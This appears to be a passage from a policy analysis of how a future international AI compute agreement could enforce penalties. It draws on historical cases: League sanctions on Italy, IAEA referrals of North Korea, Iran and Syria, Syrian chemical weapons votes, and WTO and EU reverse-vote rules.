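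- *Private records.* Minutes or memoirs may show whether leaders considered the penalty when deciding whether to cheat.

A new compute agreement would have no such record. Its members would learn most from the first small, undisputed breach, such as a refused inspection, because a council that cannot respond to such a breach is unlikely to respond to a disputed training run.

### How many agreements contain penalties

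Many treaties have no penalty clause. In *What's left out and why?* (2013), the published version of the 2012 paper, Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and found formal punishment provisions in 77 (33%).

| Subject | Agreements in the sample | With a punishment provision |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
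| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |

The figure for security agreements is surprisingly low given how dangerous cheating on them can be, and Koremenos (2016) treats it as a puzzle in *Punishment provisions*. Even this figure overstates how many security agreements promise a penalty, because a right to complain to the Security Council counts as a punishment provision. The Biological Weapons Convention is included on that basis, although it only lets an injured party ask for a later vote.

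Koremenos estimated that a strong temptation to cheat raises the probability of a written penalty by about 29 percentage points on average, while having only two parties lowers it by about 20. A compute agreement would be a security agreement with a strong temptation to cheat on activities that are hard to observe. For such an agreement, her published coefficients imply a 25% chance of a written penalty with two parties and 64% with more. The effect of hard-to-observe behaviour is statistically uncertain, and leaving it out lowers the figures to 12% and 45%. Either way, it would be normal for a compute agreement between Washington and Beijing to contain no formal penalty.

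States can punish cheating even when their agreement has no penalty clause. Thirteen agreements in the sample lacked one, although their predicted probability of having one was at least 50 percent. Their members tended to have more dissimilar political systems and more unequal military power. Koremenos thinks that such states often leave punishment unwritten so that they can decide case by case. She found some form of enforcement in five of the thirteen and a clear failure of cooperation in one. This is modest support for her view, and the comparison of political systems covers only seven of the thirteen. But the United States and China have very different political systems, so if her argument is right, they would probably leave punishment unwritten too.

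Her work is less clear about who punishes. The 2013 article says that in most cases the members themselves do, or bodies that the agreement creates. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, says that agreements usually delegate punishment to an existing international organisation. The difference matters to a drafter because an existing organisation has its own members and vetoes, which would apply to any vote on punishment.

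### The argument that China would block enforcement

Some sceptics think compute agreements could not rely on such sanctions because China would probably be a party. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. They expect it to treat an AI agreement the same way, with American courts making American companies comply and the Chinese Communist Party ensuring that Chinese companies do not. They add that China would gain by slowing everybody else down because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

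The prediction that China would block enforcement is plausible, but under the MIRI draft the United States could block it just as easily. Any government powerful enough to matter would want to prevent its own punishment, so the accused's veto is at least as much of a problem as China's character. Their evidence is also selective. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record, where other governments knew about the cheating and did too little about it. Cases where a threat deterred a violation would be much harder for historians to find.

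Dodge and Hochberg also claim that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, trained models or engineering talent. According to a note at the end of the article, Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this claim, and the authors edited it. The claim is too sweeping, since a limit on chips also limits computing time. It has more force for talent and for undiscovered secret sites.

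China's interests might also change. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the Washington summit, reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda. A Chinese government that shared this concern would have its own reason to punish a third country for a dangerous training run, though it would still have no reason to vote for its own punishment.

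Dodge and Hochberg propose that Washington deny China advanced chips and chip-making tools on its own authority and press its allies to do the same. This has the advantage of not requiring China's vote. But a state can threaten to withhold only what it is still supplying. If the United States and its allies already refuse to sell China advanced chips, they would need some other threat to deter a breach. If they had agreed to supply some chips while China complied, they could stop the shipments without asking the council.

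## What happened when weapons agreements left the penalty to a later vote

Governments have several times promised to punish a breach and later had to decide whether to keep the promise. The earliest of these promises was meant to take effect without a later decision.

### The League's automatic penalty

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations to keep the peace. Article 16 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, covered any member that went to war without first taking its dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council. It treated that act alone ("ipso facto") as an act of war against every other member, and the others undertook "immediately" to cut off all trade and finance with the offender. Article 5 required unanimity for most Council decisions, but the economic penalty did not seem to need a Council decision. Only military measures waited for the Council's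 recommendation.

Someone still had to determine that a breach of the League Covenant had occurred. On 4 October 1921, less than two years after the Covenant took effect, the League's Assembly adopted what *Economic Sanctions and International Security* describes as nineteen "interpretative and qualifying resolutions". *Economic Sanctions*, a December 1935 newspaper article on Papers Past, reprints them. The fourth made it "the duty of each member of the League to decide for itself" whether a breach had taken place. Others had the Council recommend a starting date and a joint plan, let the economic pressure increase in stages, and allowed some states to postpone their part.

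The Assembly meant these rules as a stopgap until members ratified amendments to Article 16, which did not happen. In practice, the rules turned an automatic sanction into one that depended on more than fifty separate decisions.

### Italy, 1935–36

Italy tested this arrangement. Its troops clashed with Ethiopian forces at the wells of Walwal in December 1934, and Ethiopia appealed to the League that month. The Council postponed discussion in January 1935 after both governments promised to settle the matter between themselves. Italy spent much of the year shipping troops to its East African colonies and invaded on 3 October.

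The minutes in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936) show that the Council took only four days to reach its finding against Italy. On 7 October a committee of six members, relying largely on Italy's own military communiqués, reported that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The Italian delegate, Baron Aloisi, asked for one more day to consult Rome. The Council's President refused and asked the members one by one whether they agreed with the report. Fourteen did, including Ethiopia, and Italy's objection could not block the finding.

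The Assembly took up the matter two days later. Its President said he would not propose a vote and would treat silence as agreement. Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented. Some later accounts wrongly describe a ballot. TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions*, for example, gives the result as fifty votes to one with three abstentions. The difference matters to drafters because a government that would hesitate to vote against Italy in public could agree by saying nothing.

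A committee of League members, excluding the two parties to the dispute, then drew up the measures. It adopted an arms embargo on 11 October and a ban on loans and credit on 14 October. On 19 October it added bans on imports from Italy and on sales to Italy of goods such as rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore and transport animals. The trade measures took effect on 18 November, 42 days after the finding.

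The committee also tried to spread the cost of sanctions more evenly. It asked members to buy from one another what they had bought from Italy, and to negotiate with any country that lost sales. By the end of January 1936, 50 governments had put the arms embargo into force and 44 the import ban, a high rate for a procedure that left each state to judge for itself. Switzerland, Italy's neighbour, had not accepted the import ban, and Argentina's was still a bill before its parliament.

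The embargo's weak point was that its list of goods left out oil, which Italy had to import and which its army's lorries and aircraft ran on. On 6 November a smaller committee agreed to extend the embargo to further goods once conditions would make the extension effective. It did not ask experts to study oil until 22 January. They reported on 12 February that an oil embargo would work if the United States, which was not a League member, held its sales to Italy at their level before 1935. If the League's members acted alone, they would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to get.

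The experts also estimated that Italy's stocks would delay the full effect of a universal embargo by three to three and a half months. If every supplier had stopped selling on the day of the report, Italy would have begun to run short between the middle and the end of May. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May. If Italy's stocks had been about the same size in November, an embargo that began then, with the other trade measures, could have taken full effect by early March at the latest.

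Besides American supplies, another obstacle to an oil embargo was British and French fear that it would lead to war with Italy. France also wanted Italy's help against Germany. On 2 November Pierre Laval, the French premier, told the sanctions committee that France would apply the Covenant while seeking a friendly settlement, according to a telegram to Washington, *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*. On 10 December Britain and France submitted a plan to both sides that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia. The plan collapsed amid public anger in Britain, but Mussolini had learned that the two governments most able to enforce the sanctions were willing to bargain.

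On 6 July 1936, two months after the fall of Addis Ababa, the committee voted to lift the sanctions from 15 July. Papers Past's *End of Sanctions*, a news report from Geneva, gives the committee chairman's assessment that Italy had lost about half its gold reserve and that countries applying sanctions had halved their imports from Italy. So the sanctions hurt Italy's economy but did not stop the war. Haiti's delegate noted that Italy took 23% of his country's exports and asked the committee to study compensation, which suggests that the promise to share the costs had not been kept for every country.

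### The atomic agency's referrals

The League's successor, the United Nations, has no equivalent of the automatic clause. When the IAEA's Board refers a case, the Security Council still has to decide what to do. A substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

Between 1991 and 2011 the Board found six states in non-compliance. Iraq was already under UN sanctions for invading Kuwait. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own past violations, which the Board reported to the Council for information only. Only the referrals of North Korea, Iran and Syria gave the Council a new decision to make about penalties.

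#### North Korea

In 1992, IAEA inspectors concluded from samples that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium, a material for nuclear weapons, than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that waste from the process was hidden. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Inspectors could only infer how much plutonium was missing, but nobody could dispute the refusal. On 1 April the agency's Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya opposed and four members abstaining.

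The Security Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, which passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to honour its obligations but contained no sanctions. China wanted to settle the matter through talks and might have vetoed a stronger text.

In June 1994 the United States circulated proposals for sanctions, but they never came to a vote because former President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a bargain. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years. The prospect of sanctions may have helped to produce the deal, so the fact that none were imposed in 1993–94 was not simply a failure. American military preparations may also have helped, and no one can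 tell from the record how much each contributed.

The deal broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and declared in January 2003 that it had left the NPT. On 12 February the Board referred the case to the Council again, by 31 votes to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. The Council discussed the referral in April and adopted nothing.

On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed an arms embargo, a ban on nuclear and missile goods, and asset freezes. This came thirteen and a half years after the Board's original finding, and by then North Korea had the weapon that the agreement was meant to prevent. The Council could evidently act within a week once the breach was a public test that also offended China.

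#### Iran

Iran's referral is the clearest case of the intended process leading to sanctions. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and in November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for eighteen years. The IAEA's Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, after talks with France, Germany and the United Kingdom had broken down and Iran had restarted part of its programme. The vote was 22 to 1, with Venezuela against and twelve countries abstaining, including Russia and China. The Board still did not decide when it would inform the Security Council.

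The International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted on 4 February 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, by 27 votes to 3 with five abstentions. Russia and China voted in favour this time, after securing an understanding that the Council would wait until at least March before acting. Iran responded by ending its voluntary cooperation with broader inspections, so the agency saw less of the nuclear programme just as the Council took it up. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium in a chain of 164 centrifuges.

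In a statement by its President on 29 March, the Council asked Iran to suspend enrichment and requested a report in 30 days. On 31 July it adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar opposed. The resolution demanded suspension by 31 August and expressed the Council's "intention" to adopt sanctions if Iran refused. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of listed people and companies.

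The first sanctions came fifteen months after the Board's finding. This decision delay, the time from a finding to the start of the response that the vote authorises, would have been 37 months if the Board had made its finding on the evidence of November 2003. A state that cannot win the vote on penalties may therefore still gain considerable time by postponing the finding.

Russia and China used the last four months to narrow the sanctions. The final text exempted equipment for light-water reactors, which protected the power station Russia was building at Bushehr, and it replaced a travel ban with a request for vigilance. Russia supported the sanctions partly because they no longer affected its own contract. The Council added to these measures over the following years, and they were among the sanctions that the snapback restored in 2025.

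#### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria bulldozed the site, allowed IAEA inspectors one visit in June 2008 and refused their further requests. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. On 9 June its Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against.

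The Security Council discussed the report behind closed doors on 14 July and took no action. Opponents of action argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten anyone. The objection had some merit, because sanctions could not undo the construction and the reactor was already gone. Accepting this argument, however, rewards a violator for destroying the evidence. A state that had copied a forbidden AI model elsewhere and dismantled the cluster that trained it could make a similar argument, with less justification because the model would still exist.

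### The promise in Resolution 2118

Syria's chemical weapons are a longer test, because this time the Council itself had promised in advance to act. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated a deal with Washington for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile.

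The Council wrote this into Resolution 2118 on 27 September. All fifteen members, including Russia and China, voted for it (UN Security Council meeting record, 2013). The resolution required Syria to follow a destruction plan drawn up by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (UN Security Council, *S/RES/2118 (2013)*). Inspections were to begin within four days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013).

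In the penalty clause, from the extract printed by Rappler (2013), the Council "decides" in the event of non-compliance "to impose measures under Chapter VII". That chapter of the UN Charter allows the Council to order binding sanctions or authorise force. Non-compliance expressly included any use of chemical weapons "by anyone" in Syria.

Although the clause said "decides to impose," it named no measures and only another resolution could supply them, so the penalty was not automatic. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told the Council at the meeting that the text did not allow any automatic use of coercive measures. Everyone who voted for the clause knew that Russia could veto the resolution needed to carry it out.

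The agreement still achieved a lot at first. By 23 June 2014, Syria had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. The American threat of force probably contributed more to this than the promise of a later resolution, but both were in place at the time.

### From chlorine to a vetoed draft

Reports of chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, before the last shipment left. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon but lets states keep it because it has many civilian uses. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which reported in September that somebody had used a toxic chemical, almost certainly chlorine, "systematically and repeatedly" in three villages. The mission's mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

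Resolution 2118 covered chemical weapons use by anyone, so its condition was now met whoever had dropped the chlorine. The Council imposed no measures. In March 2015 it adopted Resolution 2209, which condemned chlorine attacks and repeated the threat of Chapter VII measures. Venezuela abstained and the other fourteen members voted in favour. Members could agree to repeat the threat because doing so committed none of them to carry it out.

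It was reasonable to object to acting at this stage, because a ban on helicopter sales to Syria would make little sense if a rebel group had used the chlorine. On 7 August 2015 the Council therefore unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which created a Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The JIM began full operations in November, more than a year after the mission had confirmed the attacks.

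The JIM examined nine cases. On 24 August 2016 it reported that Syrian government forces had carried out two chlorine attacks, at Talmenes in 2014 and Sarmin in 2015, and that the Islamic State group had used sulfur mustard at Marea. In October it attributed a third chlorine attack, at Qmenas, to the government. The main evidence against the government was that the chlorine had fallen from helicopters, which the rebels did not have.

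The Council now had the attribution it had lacked in 2014. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, said the Council had nobody to sanction because the August report named no individuals. In November Russia nonetheless joined the other members in renewing the JIM for another year.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States brought a sanctions draft to a vote on 28 February 2017. It listed eleven people and ten organisations and would have banned the sale of helicopters to the Syrian government. Nine members voted in favour, the number required. Bolivia, China and Russia voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained. The Chinese and Russian vetoes defeated the draft six months after the first attribution and two and a half years after the fact-finding mission had confirmed that somebody was using chlorine.

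China argued that it was too early to act while the investigation continued. Russia disputed the evidence and said that sanctions would harm peace talks, which was a plausible concern. But Russian aircraft had been fighting for the Syrian government since September 2015, so a vote for sanctions would have punished Russia's own partner for how it was fighting the war.

### How the investigators became a target

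On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. On 12 April Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution demanding that Syria give investigators flight logs and access to air bases. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) took up the case under a mandate that was due to expire in November.

The sponsors of a resolution to renew the JIM's mandate called a vote on 24 October, two days before the report was due. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, saying it wanted to read the report first. The report, issued on 26 October, held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin. Russia vetoed a second renewal on 16 November. The next day, Japan proposed an extension of only thirty days. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it too, and the mandate ended.

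Russia had substantive objections. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and had taken no samples at the air base from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. They relied on witnesses, videos, the crater and samples that others had collected. But the chemical evidence was strong, because impurities in the sarin matched the precursor from Syria's declared stockpile. If Russia had objected only to the methods, it could have supported a one-month extension of the mandate and insisted on a visit. Its own proposal would have extended the JIM's mandate but required it to reconsider its conclusions.

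Russia turned against the JIM's investigators when their findings became more damaging to its ally Syria. It voted to create the JIM in 2015, before the investigators had accused anyone, and to renew it in 2016, after they had accused Syria but before any state had put a sanctions draft to the vote. It refused to renew it in 2017, after members had tried to use the findings for sanctions and the United States had fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. This timing does not prove that fear of sanctions explains the vetoes, because the sarin finding was also more damaging than the chlorine findings. It suggested that Syria had kept part of the arsenal whose removal Russia had helped to arrange.

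The pressure on investigators continued outside the Council. On 13 April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on Syria and on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, so the officers may have had more than one aim. Syria later refused to let the OPCW's new attribution team into the country. In November 2018 Russia and others opposed the budget that would fund the team, but it passed by 99 votes to 27.

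If a compute agreement gave its council a vote on penalties, its inspectors would probably face similar attacks on their mandate, budget and access. The JIM was especially exposed because it needed a new vote each year to continue, so its opponents could wait for the renewal without having to refute its findings.

### The treaty members vote instead

With the Council blocked, the supporters of attribution turned to the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto in the Conference of members. Members should seek consensus, but if they cannot reach it within 24 hours, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. This rule had been in the treaty from the start, but members were now willing to use it on a question that divided them so deeply.

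Eleven governments asked for a special session, and on 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The organisation formed an Investigation and Identification Team, which reported on 8 April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine.

The next steps resembled the Council's treatment of Iran. On 9 July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. The decision needed the support of two thirds of all members, or 28 states, and 29 voted in favour. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and nine abstained. If two supporters had abstained, the process would have stopped there.

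Syria met none of the conditions. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office. This was the first time it had suspended a member's rights. The decision came just over a year after the finding on Ltamenah, and more than six and a half years after the first confirmed use of chlorine.

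The penalty was mild. Syria still had all its duties under the convention, and a government that had survived ten years of civil war could manage without a vote in The Hague. The Conference could not order an arms embargo. It could recommend collective measures to its members or bring the matter to the Security Council, where Russia could veto action again. Moving the vote to a body without vetoes therefore made a penalty possible, but only one that this body had the power to impose.

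Governments that did not wait for a collective vote acted much sooner. The United States sanctioned eighteen Syrian officials in January 2017, less than five months after the JIM's first attribution, and the European Union followed in March. The American missile strike came three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. In April 2018 American, British and French forces struck Syrian sites a week after an attack in Douma, before the OPCW's inspectors had begun work there. The drawback was that these governments acted on their own judgement of the evidence, and the Security Council had not authorised the strikes.

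### The delays compared

The table counts from the finding on which the deciding body could have acted. It leaves out measures that governments took alone.

| Case | Finding | Collective penalty | Decision delay | What mainly shaped the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, League of Nations | 7 October 1935 | Trade sanctions, 18 November 1935 | 42 days | Wide agreement, but no oil embargo |
| North Korea, Security Council | 1 April 1993 | Sanctions, 14 October 2006 | 13 years 6 months | China's preference for talks, the 1994 deal, then a nuclear test |
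| Iran, Security Council | 24 September 2005 | Sanctions, 23 December 2006 | 15 months | Staged deadlines and exemptions that won over Russia and China |
| Syria's reactor, Security Council | 9 June 2011 | None | – | Opposition from Russia and China; reactor already destroyed |
| Syria's chemical weapons, Security Council | 24 August 2016 | None; draft vetoed 28 February 2017 | – | Russia was fighting on Syria's side |
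| Syria's chemical weapons, OPCW | 8 April 2020 | Rights suspended, 21 April 2021 | 12 months | Two-thirds majority, no veto |

An average of these delays would be meaningless. There are only six rows, three of them are about Syria, and the last two concern the same weapons programme. The choice of starting date is also partly political. Counting from the evidence of 2003 more than doubles Iran's delay, and counting from the test cuts North Korea's to five days.

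The cases in the table were chosen because they are famous, and crises become famous when they are hard to settle. Because the table covers penalties, it omits Romania and Libya, which confessed and whose violations ended. It also omits an unknown number of governments that complied because they feared a referral. But choosing famous cases can also leave out failures, and the record would look worse if the table included the Iran-Iraq war. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran throughout much of the 1980s, and UN investigators repeatedly confirmed it, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions for it.

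The rows support a few limited conclusions. A collective body can impose a penalty within six weeks, as the League did. A clear finding does not guarantee a penalty, even when the deciding body has promised one in writing. Firmer wording alone does not seem to help much either. In 2006 the Council expressed only an "intention" to sanction Iran, and it imposed sanctions within four months of the deadline. In 2013 it "decided" to impose measures on Syria but never did.

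The outcomes appear to have depended more on the accused state's supporters than on the agreement's wording. Austria and Hungary sided with Italy but could not block the sanctions. Russia and China wanted to protect their trade with Iran, and the sanctions' sponsors could exempt that trade. No exemption would have satisfied Russia over Syria, because the sanctions were aimed at the conduct of a war that Russia was helping to fight. This is an interpretation based on few cases, and North Korea fits it only loosely. China shielded North Korea for years, then voted for sanctions while remaining its main trading partner.

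None of the accused in the table could veto its own punishment. Italy, which had a permanent seat on the League's Council, is the closest match to the United States or China under a compute agreement. The other members found against Italy in four days, then took the winter to decide against cutting off its oil.

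## Choosing the voting rule and what happens if no decision is taken

Suppose each of five states independently favours punishing a violator with a probability of 0.5. If each state holds a veto, so that all five must agree, sanctions start about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). If any one state can insist on sanctions, they start about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.969). The difference comes entirely from the voting rule, since the states' preferences are the same in both cases.

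A reverse vote comes close to the second rule when each of the five can veto a resolution to stop the sanctions. An ordinary majority lies in between.

| Chance that each state favours punishment | All five must agree | Three of five must agree | Any one can insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 6% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 94% | 99.97% |

Real votes are correlated, because governments see the same evidence and allies tend to vote together. Suppose all five vote the same way half the time, with for and against equally likely, and otherwise decide independently. The 3% then becomes 27% and the 97% becomes 73%. If the five always agreed, the voting rule would make no difference.

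If one of the five is the accused's protector and will never vote to punish it, a rule that needs all five votes never produces a penalty, even if the votes of the other four are correlated. If any one of the five can insist on a penalty, the other four still produce one 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), assuming each independently favors it half the time.

The reverse vote makes it more likely that an innocent state is punished, as the table's first row shows. Suppose the accused is innocent, but weak evidence gives each of five states a 20% chance of believing the charge. They almost never punish the accused if all five must agree, but they do so about two times in three if one is enough, as it is under the reverse vote.

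Negotiators must also settle what happens if the council never reaches a decision. Under a forward vote the accused goes unpunished, and under a reverse vote the sanctions begin. This default may matter more than the number of votes required, because a government that would be embarrassed to defend a violator openly can often delay a meeting or ask for another report.

### Trade retaliation before and after 1995

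Trade disputes offer the cleanest comparison, because largely the same governments brought similar complaints under both kinds of rule. GATT's members settled disputes by consensus, including the accused government, so it could block the appointment of a panel to hear the case, the adoption of the panel's report, or permission for the winner to retaliate.

GATT's members authorised retaliation only once in 47 years. In 1952 they allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour to 60,000 tonnes a year, in response to US restrictions on dairy imports. The Dutch never enforced the limit, and the United States kept its restrictions.

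Despite the veto, roughly nine in ten governments with a valid complaint got at least part of what they wanted, according to Robert Hudec, an American trade lawyer who studied the complaints brought between 1948 and 1989. Governments that lost a case often accepted the result because they expected to bring complaints of their own. The veto did more damage in the 1980s, when losing governments blocked reports more often.

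The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT's institutions in 1995, reversed the consensus rule. Members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser does not comply in time, the winner can ask to suspend trade concessions, and the same rule applies to that request. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the size of the suspension, which must match the harm.

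WTO members have since authorised retaliation many times and for much larger sums. In 1999 the United States won the right to retaliate against $191 million of European trade a year over the European Union's rules on banana imports. In 2002 the EU won the right to retaliate against $4 billion of American trade a year over tax breaks for exporters. It began adding duties in March 2004, and Congress voted to repeal the tax breaks that October.

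Punishment was still slow under the new rule. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in October 2004 and received permission to retaliate in October 2019, against $7.5 billion of trade a year. Members could no longer block the case, but litigating it took fifteen years. WTO retaliation also covers only continuing harm, so a violator keeps whatever it gained in the meantime. These limits are tolerable for aircraft subsidies but would be much less tolerable for a training run that lasts a few months.

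Losing governments then gained a new way to block rulings, by appealing them. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Governments appoint its members by ordinary consensus. The United States argued that the body had exceeded its powers and refused to agree to new appointments. From 11 December 2019 only one member remained.

Under WTO rules, governments cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, and the reverse consensus rule never applies. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case against the Indonesian ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States has done it too.

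Other governments have found partial ways round this. The EU, China and several other members agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States did not join. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent appeals to the empty appeals body. A drafter who reverses the vote on penalties should therefore check every appointment and appeal that must come before that vote.

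### Deficit fines in the European Union

The body that has to propose the penalty is another weak point, as the EU's experience with budget deficits shows. EU governments should keep their deficits below 3% of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors them and recommends action, and finance ministers decide in the Council.

At first the ministers used a forward vote. In November 2003 France and Germany had both exceeded the limit, and the Commission recommended giving each the last formal warning before sanctions. Neither recommendation won the required majority, and the ministers agreed to suspend both procedures. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's.

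The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2004 the Court annulled the suspension because the rules gave ministers no power to declare one. But it also held that it could not review their failure to reach a majority, since there was no decision to annul. Ministers could therefore still get the same result as a suspension by not deciding.

In 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the EU changed to a reverse vote. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a qualified majority, which depends on both population and the number of states, rejects it within ten days. The standard fine was 0.2% of national income.

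The cases of Spain and Portugal tested the rule in 2016. On 12 July the ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action on its deficit, which obliged the Commission to make a recommendation on fines. The standard fine for Spain would have been about €2 billion. Both governments asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The ministers let the recommendation stand in August. The reverse vote worked as designed, but neither country was fined because the Commission had recommended no penalty.

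There were decent reasons for leniency, since both countries had been through a severe recession and a fine would have increased the deficits it was meant to punish. But the Commission's judgement was also plainly political. Earlier that year, a journalist had asked its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why it had been lenient with France, and he answered "because it is France."

The EU has levied fines under these rules only for false statistics. In 2015 it fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and in 2018 it fined Austria €26.8 million over the debts of the province of Salzburg. Fines for this offence still required ministers to vote in favour, yet the reverse vote on deficits has produced no fines. Investigators could establish the misreporting from the accounts, the sums were small, and no minister had to judge another government's economic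 policy. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a clear breach and an affordable penalty can matter more than the direction of the vote.

### Unanimity and a majority vote over Hungary

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets members suspend a government's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's values, such as the rule of law. The accused has no vote, but every other government must first agree that the breach exists. Even if each of the other 26 independently had a 98% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only 59%.

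In practice, there was almost no chance of a unanimous vote against Poland or Hungary. The European Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, and neither case came to a vote on whether a breach existed. When a rule requires unanimity, excluding the accused state from the vote achieves little if two states face similar accusations.

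The EU then took a different route with a 2020 regulation that allows the Council to withhold EU money when a government's breaches of the rule of law threaten the Union's budget. The Commission had proposed a reverse vote, but governments chose a forward vote by qualified majority, which normally means 15 of the 27 members with at least 65% of the population. On 15 December 2022, the Council froze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary, less than eight months after the Commission had opened the case.

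The majority rule was only part of the reason. The regulation replaced a broad judgement about the state of Hungarian democracy with a narrower one about corruption and public contracts. The penalty was also easy to apply, because the Commission only had to withhold payments and no government had to give up trade.

Hungary still had some leverage. The governments agreed to freeze less than the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed, in the same week that Hungary dropped its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and on a minimum corporate tax. The official reason for the lower figure was that Hungary had carried out some of the reforms the Commission wanted, but a state that can't veto its own punishment can still bargain with the vetoes it holds elsewhere.

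### The thirty-day clock in Resolution 2231

The UN Security Council wrote its own reverse vote into Resolution 2231. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In return, the Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006, after the IAEA referred Iran to it. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that negotiators worried one permanent member could veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

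Their solution is in paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints in full. The procedure runs as follows:

- *Day 0.* A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal.
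- *Day 10.* If no member has submitted a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's President must submit one.
- *Day 30.* The Council must have voted on the draft by now.
- *Midnight GMT after day 30.* If the Council has not adopted the draft, six earlier resolutions apply again as they did before the deal.

The important choice is to have the Security Council vote on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief, rather than on whether to reimpose sanctions. A resolution to continue the relief needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution, so a permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto it. The sanctions also return if the Council never votes.

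Germany had no permanent seat and no veto. It could start the process, but completing it required either a permanent member's veto or a shortage of votes. For the permanent members in the deal, the rule was almost identical to the one under which any one of five members can force action.

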